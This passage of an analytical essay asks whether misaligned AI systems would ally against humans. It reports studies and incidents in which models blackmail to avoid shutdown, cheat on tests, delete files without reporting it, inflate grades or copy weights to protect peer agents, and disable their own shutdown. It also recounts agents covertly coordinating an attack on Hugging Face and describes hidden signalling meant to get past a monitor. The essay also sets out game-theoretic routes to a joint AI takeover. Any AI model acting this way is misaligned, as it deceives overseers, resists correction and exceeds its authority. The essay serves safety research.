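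0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of each person's forecasts. Ignorance alone can produce a higher correlation than any Spiro found. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common fault.

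### What counts as too much agreement

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more generally that to say models agree too much, we need a baseline for how often unrelated models would agree, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Garg also co-wrote the study of correlated errors that they re-examine.

Suppose two unrelated models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, both models are right or both are wrong 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But if half the questions are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 50% success rate, the figure rises to 66%, even though the models are still unrelated. Unrelated models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is the most plausible one.

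When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlations on Helm shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. Some correlation remained in the Hugging Face data, where models seemed to cluster by developer and model family.

The Helm models might be independent once we allow for question difficulty, or they might be so alike that the calculation counts their shared weaknesses as question difficulty. The second happened when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared unrelated until the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. Jo and colleagues can't yet say which explanation is right for Helm. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

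The risk argument depends on the probability that the AIs are misaligned together, with no baseline subtracted for the difficulty of alignment. If five misaligned AIs end human control, the result for people is the same whether the companies copied one another or failed separately at the same hard problem.

The remedy depends on why the models are misaligned together. If the cause is that developers copy one another, governments could encourage a wider range of methods. That may not help if the cause is that alignment is hard, because a new company using its own method may also fail to align its model.

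### From shared mistakes to shared conduct

A wrong answer in an exam is different from a misaligned goal, because a misaligned AI may know exactly what its developers want and do something else. Two models may give the same wrong date for a battle because both learned from the same bad web page, but we can infer very little from this about what either would do with control of a bank. AIs can also be misaligned at the same time without sharing a goal.

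Tests of how models behave are therefore more relevant. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models came from five companies, so the tendency wasn't one developer's mistake. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so far less often.

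Cheating on tasks is a milder kind of misconduct, but it is easier to compare across models. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It counts as cheating any shortcut that the rules ban or that lies outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of 475 runs each on computer security tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect the cause is how developers train and align their models. If so, companies that use similar techniques could get similar cheating.

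In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison with a much wider spread. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free some storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The share of runs in which each model cheated included:

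| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences in cheating rates may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the large ones are hard to explain that way. Even models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

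Anthropic's blackmail results and Gray Swan's cheating rates measure different conduct in different models, and Anthropic put the models it tested under much more pressure. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that models have grown less alike since 2025. Models that behave differently on everyday tasks might still behave alike when they face shutdown and have an obvious way to prevent it.

Models can also cheat at different rates and still have correlated failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of paired runs (0.008 × 0.628). If Flash cheated every time Astra did, both would cheat in 0.8%. We can't tell from the averages which is closer to the truth, but Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes its results for each test environment, so researchers could look for overlap there.

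The figure can't go above 0.8%, however strong the correlation, because two models can't both cheat more often than the more honest one does. The same limit applies to the five families. If one family had a 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five were misaligned would be at most 1%. One trustworthy family would then offer real protection, as long as it was powerful enough that the other four couldn't ignore it.

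A low cheating rate isn't enough to identify such a family. It measures how often a model cheats in a set of tests, not how likely the model is to have goals its developers would reject. A misaligned model might behave well because it recognised the tests. If real tasks resembled Gray Swan's, a model with a 0.8% cheating rate that did a million tasks a day would cheat about 8,000 times a day.

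## Would misaligned AIs side with each other or with humans?

Misaligned AIs with different goals would compete for the same computers, energy and land. Humans might take advantage of this by offering each AI a good deal for exposing the others. Whether that would work depends on whether the AIs could get a better deal from one another.

### Why AIs might form an alliance

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals existing alongside humanity. He expects them to "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because their agreements would depend on reasoning about one another's code, and humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

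Yudkowsky gives an example in which one AI designs microscopic machines and a second AI checks the design for dangers. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through, even if it doesn't know what the checker wants. The checker must be able to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks would take more than human-level intelligence. In a simpler version, the design contains the code for a new superintelligence, and the checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

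Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, finds such arguments plausible but thinks the case doesn't need them. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker people together, as rival colonial powers did. Ruthenis attributes this to communication. He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who offers to help one colonising nation trap another. The offer is good, but the two nations meet each other far more often than the tribe. The rival nation learns of the offer while they negotiate and makes a better one, and the two agree to cheat the tribe.

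Powerful groups have also sided with weaker ones against a rival, at least for a time. In eighteenth-century North America, Britain and France each fought alongside Native American nations against the other. Most of those nations still eventually lost their land, so having a powerful ally in one war did not make them safe.

The AIs would also need to know they would get their shares after winning. Ruthenis suggests they could build a successor whose goal was a weighted sum of their own goals, and give it everything they had. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to a merger between companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other does. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers may not serve its owners well. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive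 to AIs.

A weighted sum doesn't guarantee that both AIs get something, though. Suppose A wants as large a share of the world as possible for paperclips, B wants the same for staples, and each values its share in proportion to its size. If A's share is a, the successor maximises

w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

A successor that puts a weight of 0.51 on A's goal does best by making only paperclips. The AIs would therefore have to write the division of resources into the successor's goal, or toss a coin to decide whose goal gets everything. They would also have to stop each other from sabotaging the successor while they built it. Ruthenis admits that this could be difficult but expects superintelligences to manage it, since humans sometimes agree on treaties.

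Ruthenis also sets out an argument that the AIs would not need to communicate. As they become better at reasoning, they should reason more alike, and each could then work out what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police matching alibis without rehearsing, while a third whom they hardly know would contradict them. But the AIs could predict each other and still disagree, just as two perfect chess players may foresee each other's moves and still both want to win.

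### Agreements between programs

The idea of reading one another's code has a precise form in game theory. Suppose two AIs have made a deal, and each must decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep it. If both keep it, they get 3 points each. If both break it, they get 1 each. If only one breaks it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each AI gets more points by breaking the deal, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both break it and get 1 each.

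Now suppose each AI leaves the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it decides. Both AIs could choose this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, betray it.*

Two copies of the program keep the deal, and each AI gets 3. If one AI switches to any other program, the two no longer match, so its partner's program betrays it and the AI that switched gets at most 1. Neither AI can gain by switching, which game theorists call a *program equilibrium*. The deal holds without a court, goodwill or future dealings between the AIs.

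The program is fragile, because one extra comma would make two versions that were both meant to cooperate betray each other. More complex programs avoid this by looking for a proof that the other will cooperate. But cooperation is still not the only possible outcome, because two programs that always betray are also in equilibrium, since neither AI would gain by being the only one to cooperate.

Reading each other's code also doesn't settle how much each AI gets. If the AIs have a total of 6 to divide as they like, a pair of programs can enforce a 4–2 split as well as a 3–3 split, because the AI that gets 2 still does better than it would under mutual betrayal. Each AI would prefer the programs that favour it, so they could fail to agree on which to use.

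Current AIs are far from satisfying the theory's assumptions. Nobody can read a language model's weights and prove how it will behave in a new situation. Companies also try to keep their best models' weights secret, so one company's AI can't normally inspect another's. Even if it could, it would need to know that the other AI would be running on those same weights when it made its decision.

Much more capable AIs might solve these problems, perhaps by building simpler systems to carry out their agreements. But Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if their solution shuts humans out. Humans with trustworthy tools for checking an AI's commitments could also make binding agreements with AIs.

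### The shared prize

AIs that could bind themselves to an agreement to revolt might still decline, because sharing control raises the chance of success that each of them needs. Suppose an AI values sole control of the world at 1, failure at 0 and its best non-rogue plan at 0.3. Acting alone, it would need a better than 30% chance of success. With one equal partner, success would be worth 0.5 to it, so it would need a better than 60% chance (0.3/0.5). In an equal group of four, success would be worth only 0.25, so it would refuse to join even if the revolt were certain to succeed.

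This depends on the AI valuing resources in proportion to their amount. Many goals have diminishing returns, so that the first half of the world is worth much more than the second. If the value of a share is its square root, half the world is worth about 0.71 and a quarter is worth 0.5. The chance of success that each AI needs is then much lower:

| AIs sharing equally | Value proportional to share | Value is square root of share |
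|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 42% |
| 3 | 90% | 52% |
| 4 | Would never join | 60% |
| 10 | Would never join | 95% |

With square roots, the group can grow to eleven before an equal share is worth less than 0.3.

But diminishing returns also make an AI's existing resources more valuable to it. Suppose it can lawfully hold 9% of the world's resources. That share is worth 0.09 to it if value is proportional to the share, and 0.3 if value is the square root of the share. To join one partner for an equal split, it needs at least an 18% chance of success in the first case (0.09/0.5) and a 42% chance in the second (0.3/√0.5). An AI that is easily satisfied minds sharing less, but humans can also satisfy it with fewer resources.

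An AI may gain by sharing the prize with a partner if the partner improves its odds enough. If an AI values outcomes in proportion to the resources it gets, and has a 10% chance of success alone and a 70% chance with a partner, then rebelling alone is worth 0.1 on average and sharing equally is worth 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5). If its non-rogue plan is worth 0.3, it would join the revolt but would not rebel alone. The shared-prize objection is therefore strongest against large alliances of AIs that each want everything, and it doesn't apply to AIs with the same impartial goal.

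### When any two can defeat the third

An AI has to share the gains whether it sides with humans or with another AI, so we can't use the need to share to predict which side it will choose. A game with three parties shows what else the prediction depends on.

Suppose humans, AI A and AI B are about equally powerful, any two of them can defeat the third, and the winners divide 100 units. A and B agree to take 50 each and leave humans with nothing. Humans then offer A 60 units to change sides, leaving 40 for themselves. B would now get nothing, so it offers humans 50, which is better than 40. A would then get nothing, so it makes B a new offer. An equal three-way split doesn't end the bidding, because any two parties could take 50 each instead of 33.

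In fact, no division is safe. Call the three shares h, a and b. A pair can improve on a division unless its members already have 100 between them, so a safe division would need

h + a ≥ 100, h + b ≥ 100 and a + b ≥ 100

Adding these gives 2(h + a + b) ≥ 300, so the three shares must total at least 150, but there are only 100 units.

The setup of this game doesn't make humans likely to lose. If each of the three pairs were equally likely to form, humans would be on the winning side two times out of three. To conclude that A and B would ally against humans, we would need a reason based on some difference between humans and AIs. Both AIs being misaligned with humans isn't enough, because A and B are also misaligned with each other.

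The ability to make binding agreements could be that difference. If A and B have made a binding agreement to split 50–50, A can't accept 60 from humans. But humans build the AIs and choose the conditions in which they run, so they may be able to reach an agreement with A before B can.

Fighting may also destroy part of what the parties are fighting over. If a fight would destroy a third of the total, a winning pair would have only about 67 units to divide. The pair already has about that much under an equal three-way split, so its members gain nothing by attacking. So peace can be stable when a fight would destroy at least a third of the total, even if no party cares about the others.

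Differences in power between the parties may matter more than anything they promise. If A and B can easily defeat humans, and humans would add almost nothing to either side in a fight, neither AI has much reason to offer humans a share. Bidding for human support protects humans only while that support can change the result.

Some AIs may also care somewhat about humans. A commenter on Ruthenis's post expects partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around humanity, since concern for humans is what they have in common. The fully misaligned AIs might then form an opposing coalition out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War, and the outcome would depend on how much power the partly aligned AIs held. Drexler argues more generally that AI systems with different training, information and roles need not collude, however capable they are.

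### Living under a shared law

Many critics of the takeover argument think that an AI without overwhelming power would do better by working within a system of law than by attacking it. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that war is usually more wasteful than trade, so rational parties who are well informed and able to negotiate should prefer a settlement, even if they share no values.

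For example, suppose an AI has a 70% chance of winning a war with humans over 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The AI can expect 60 from fighting (70 − 10) and humans can expect 20 (30 − 10). Any settlement that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both sides than war.

Hanson thinks people should worry more about sharing laws with future AIs than about sharing values with them. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares a world of vastly superior robots to a country where you might retire. You would choose the country for its low prices and protection from thieves, not for how its people answered a survey about values. Humans might have little labour to sell, but they could live comfortably on what they owned if the robots respected property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that robots would then have no more reason to exterminate humans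 than we have to exterminate retirees. He assumes that the robots gain power gradually and peacefully, and that the law they share with humans also keeps the peace among the robots.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why the strong might keep obeying a law that protects the weak. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade most of the group, weighted by power, to change sides at about the same time. Every member they approach might report them, so the risk of discovery grows as the plot does. If the plot succeeds, it also sets a precedent, and some of the plotters may belong to the next minority to be robbed. Both deterrents could work on AIs that have no sympathy for humans.

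They work less well if there is an obvious line between humans and AIs. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs, plotters can rely on that expectation without approaching anyone. An AI may also treat humans as a special case and not see their defeat as a threat to itself. The post therefore warns against giving humans and AIs separate legal systems, and suggests that a wide variety of robots and human–robot combinations would make the line harder to see.

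The number of powerful AIs also matters. Three agents that hold as much power as everyone else combined can organise a takeover more easily than millions of agents can. If a handful of companies own nearly all the most capable AIs, and each company's AIs act together, the world will be closer to the three-agent case.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies to Hanson that AIs able to merge their goals would have no reason to settle disputes by law, let alone by a law that also protects humans. The post points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. This might keep obedient AIs out of an alliance against humans, but it would also put them at a disadvantage against AIs that had merged.

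### What humans can offer

Even if AIs would benefit from trade and law, they might not want humans as partners. Humans negotiate slowly, which is the weakness in Ruthenis's story about the tribe. Humans could have AIs negotiate for them, but they would then have to trust those AIs.

Humans also find it hard to make promises that an AI would believe. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this worse, because an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals gains by replacing that AI with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and the state will side with the company. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace.

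They argue that giving AIs a legal right not to be shut down doesn't solve the problem, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs become more capable. A settlement has the same weakness when power is shifting. In the war example, if the AI's chance of winning later rises to 95%, it can then expect 85 units from a war, leaving humans at most 15 from any settlement. An AI that promises today to be content with 70 may therefore not keep its word. Humans who foresee this have a motive to fight early, while they can still expect 20.

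Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new medicine. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace.

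That reason is stronger the longer the trade is likely to last. Suppose the trade is worth 3 units a year to an AI, while seizing everything would bring 20 units and end the trade. If the trade has a 90% chance each year of continuing for another, the trade is worth 30 units in total (3/0.1) and the AI should keep trading. If the chance is 80%, the trade is worth only 15 (3/0.2) and the AI should attack.

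Humans may have something to sell even when AIs are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics.

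This only works if humans don't use much of whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. An AI short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

In an online discussion of an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Seth Herd argued that trade would not protect humans for long because developers can make new AI workers whenever there is a job to do. Humans might still find work at a low enough wage, but that might not be enough to live on. He also worried that property rights would give a misaligned AI time to collect resources until it could safely ignore everyone else's property rights. Salib replied that there were "no guarantees", but he expected useful trade to last substantially longer than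 most people assume.

Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, humans and AIs, and gives no reason why the AIs would be on the same side. They suggest that treating AIs as one player may be accurate for the first human-level AI, if its copies have identical goals and can coordinate. They concede that easy coordination among copies could also remove the incentives that make AI rights safe, so they would not give AIs a right to copy themselves. They also oppose comprehensive privacy rights for AIs, because an AI could then develop new capabilities in secret. Humans would find it harder to judge its power, which would make conflict more likely.

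Another participant argued that an AI should be wary of allying with other AIs. After a successful revolt, it would face AIs that thought as fast as it did and had already shown they could be ruthless. The AIs would also have to keep the servers and the electricity grid running without people. Herd answered that an AI able to copy itself and run any number of robots needs partners much less than a human does. If he is right, humans are most valuable as allies while AIs still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, and an AI that sides with humans during that period may have no reason to continue once robots can do the work.

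## Evidence on whether AIs cooperate unasked

In 2026 researchers saw AIs help one another when nobody had told them to. AIs can cooperate by pooling their work on a task, by protecting one another (for instance, one might give another a better grade than it deserves so that people don't shut it down), or by pursuing a shared aim that outlasts their tasks. A joint takeover would require something like the third kind of cooperation. If no single developer's AIs could take over alone, AIs from different developers would have to cooperate, not just copies of one model.

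### Copies of one model

The largest case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company ran tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 went on to attack another company, Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

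The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They divided up the work, and some became organisers. One organiser gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work that started with it. Most agents gave their discoveries away. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no agents free-riding on the work of others. But the agents did get in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

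Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tests so that others could learn from the results. One agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay for two hours, but appears to have given in after another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of risky experiment, however, abandoned its own attempt because it thought the benefit was too small.

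These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Several of the volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves, so they thought they were giving up little. The agents also had nothing to divide among themselves, since many had tests that were impossible to pass honestly, and a trick that worked for one agent might work for all of them. Misaligned AIs with competing goals would not have that advantage.

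The investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human. When they searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the group instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents already in the group when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

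This weakens the idea that big conspiracies are fragile because any member might report them. An agent that refuses to join but keeps quiet does little to protect people. But these agents had no obvious way to reach a human, and a developer could provide one.

The investigators couldn't read so many transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying, but couldn't rule this out. Some of the findings therefore depend on the kind of oversight that cooperation between AIs could undermine.

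About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether we count them as hundreds of AIs or as two, they all came from OpenAI, so we can infer little about how rival companies' AIs would treat each other. Wijk and colleagues do mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, which suggests that OpenAI's agents aren't the only ones using them.

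### What training had taught the agents

"Unasked" needs some qualification, because the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators this, and although they didn't check it, OpenAI has since confirmed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trains its frontier models to hand out work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and began to look for partners even when they didn't have the tool.

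In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised ways to collaborate during training, and training reinforced this behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the internal model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Agents that joined the group also received requests from other agents, and may have taken these for instructions. One agent stopped because it judged that its next step would be unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. Such obedience can spread one agent's bad decision through a large group, even if most members aren't trying to rebel.

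So the incident is poor evidence that AIs feel a natural solidarity, but better evidence that teamwork learned for good reasons can spread to settings where nobody wants it. That may be just as worrying, because developers will still have reasons to teach teamwork. Thousands of agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof by sharing ideas with OpenAI's approval, and any company that wants to sell teams of agents has a motive to train them to cooperate.

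Developers can try to make models more selective about cooperating with other agents. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during these tests when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That result concerns break-ins, not cooperation, but it shows that the agents' conduct depended strongly on their working conditions.

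### Protecting another AI

The July agents were trying to pass tests, and helping one another was useful for that. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI when doing so did not help with its assigned task.

The researchers gave each model an office task that would decide another agent's fate. In one scenario, the model had to grade the agent's financial results by the company's rules. The results were bad enough to require a C, and a C would lead to the agent's shutdown. In another, the model had to move recent files off a server that was about to close. The other agent's weights were on the server, in a file too old to qualify. The researchers checked whether the model raised the grade or saved the weights. Other scenarios tested whether it would disable the shutdown system, or apply the rules only when it thought people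 were watching.

The model also received information about how well it had worked with the other agent, but no instruction to protect that agent. Depending on the version, the other agent had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

The researchers tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All of them protected the other agent in at least some runs, and the rate reached 99% in the most extreme condition. They more often protected agents that had been cooperative, but also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative. The presence of another agent also made models more protective of themselves. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the research group's newsletter, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when another agent existed, but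 rarely when it was alone.

These models came from six companies, so the tendency is common across the industry. That doesn't show whether one company's model would protect another company's, because the main comparison is between agents with good and bad records, regardless of who made them. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances*, a post on a company blog, quotes a run in which Gemini 3 refused to delete an agent called "Gemini Agent 2" after copying it to another machine. The name suggests that Gemini was protecting a model from its own family, but a single run can't show that it would have deleted an agent called Claude.

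A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, gives better evidence. In its new runs, five of the models again gave more protection to agents with better records in most scenarios. The replicators then replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in protection between the AI and the human.

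If that result holds up, the models are not siding with AIs against humans and may just be reluctant to harm a colleague. They might then protect a rival company's AI too, since they already treat people the same way, and people are much less like them. But the test could have missed a moderate difference. With 50 runs on each side and rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 20 percentage points in a single comparison.

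A lenient overseer is dangerous whatever its reason for being lenient, because a company that relies on one AI to report another's misconduct needs an honest report even when the consequence is a shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes openly refused the job because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal also obstructs the people in charge, but they know about it and can give the job to someone else, which they can't do if the model quietly changes a grade.

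### Whether the scenarios prompt the protection

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that peer preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The models read some documents, learned about the relationship and acted on it.

Critics of such tests can reply that a scenario may suggest an action without asking for it. Here the model learns that a trusted colleague is about to disappear and that a small change to a file would prevent this. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about loyal friends, so the model might be continuing the story that the researchers began. It might behave quite differently in an office where nobody had arranged the documents to suggest saving a colleague.

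The results vary a lot with the details. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of runs when no other agent was present and in 43% when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2% and 83%. But while some models overrode the shutdown, others refused on ethical grounds, and at least one complied fully. So not every capable model protects another AI in every such test.

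Even the same model can give different results. In the replication, Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran their own unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect others more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the larger models generally protected others less than the smaller ones, so the tendency may not always grow with capability.

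Other findings make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as an artefact. Berkeley RDI reports that it also appeared in Gemini CLI, an ordinary Google product for running agents. The models also did not seem to misunderstand their instructions. When Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, its written reasoning nearly always acknowledged the conflict with its task and gave a justification. A model that was only role-playing might write the same thing, but its employer would have the same problem if it would also play that role with real files and real powers.

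Safety training may also change how a model protects other models without making it do so less often. The replicators followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. Its rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points at successive stages. Meanwhile, its rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, and its rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that tested only for copied weights would have concluded that the training had mostly worked. This was one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

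### Signals between rival models

In one experiment, models from different companies cooperated when asked to. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) studied whether two AIs could coordinate with no shared memory and no chance to agree on a code.

One AI, the sender, sees two words and learns which of them is the target. It writes a description of each word. The receiver, which runs separately, reads the descriptions and has to name the target. The two then repeat the task from scratch with the other word as the target, and they succeed only if the receiver is right both times. A receiver that guessed would succeed 25% of the time.

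When senders could write whatever they liked, five of the seven models succeeded with their own copies more than 90% of the time, often by stating which word was the target. Shirnin and Kudelya then told the senders to avoid signals that an ordinary reader would notice, and used another model to catch the obvious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded with 92% of the word pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash with 64%. None of the other five exceeded 39%.

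The researchers also paired three of the models with one another, with these success rates:

| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Pro as receiver | gpt-oss-120b as receiver | Qwen 3.6 Plus as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The models come from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and each coordinated better with its own copies than with another company's model. But the table exaggerates the difference. Shirnin and Kudelya used only 30 word pairs, and they chose pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies, which is why those scores are 100%. On the full set of 300 word pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus failed with their own copies more than 60% of the time.

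Most of the mixed pairs still did better than guessing, so separately trained models can share some signals without arranging them in advance. This makes it a little more plausible that an AI from one company could pass a hint to an overseer from another. But the receivers knew they were playing a game with a target to find. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal attempts with receivers that didn't know this, so an overseer that isn't looking for a hint may never notice it.

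AIs that can signal to each other aren't guaranteed to be loyal to each other either. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told senders to steer the receiver, a copy of the same model, to the wrong word. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled its copy on all 30 word pairs when it had to avoid obvious signals. AIs that understand each other well can use that understanding to cheat each other as well as to cooperate against others.

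### Aims that outlast a task

Some of the July agents drifted from the tests OpenAI had given them. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others looked for access and credentials that might help the group later. Since nobody had authorised this, it fits Carlsmith's definition of coordinated power-seeking, although most of the agents were copies of one model.

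The agents mostly wanted this power for a modest purpose. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time found that 97 hoped to learn how OpenAI would mark their tests. Sixty-six had a broader interest in gaining access or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. One leading organiser seems to have lost interest in the attack when it revealed nothing useful for the tests. This looks like a large group of agents cheating in an exam, with little sign that they wanted to control anything afterwards.

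However, agents that each work for only a few days could keep a project going much longer, provided that their messages survive and new agents choose to continue it. The agent that started the main discussion passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same test and more time left, and the newcomer expanded the work to hundreds of agents. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents stopped running on July 12, but a later set of agents found the old messages and took up some of the first group's practices.

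Whether such agents would cooperate for a more ambitious purpose is a separate question. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the July agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and removed even its own researchers' access.

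## Misaligned AIs that act separately

Misaligned AIs could end human control even if they don't help one another and none of them wins. Carlsmith described such a world in 2021, in a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed his report. Aschenbrenner had argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) that a dangerous AI would arrive in a world that already had many advanced AIs. He expected competition to keep it in check, as it does with dangerous people, companies and states.

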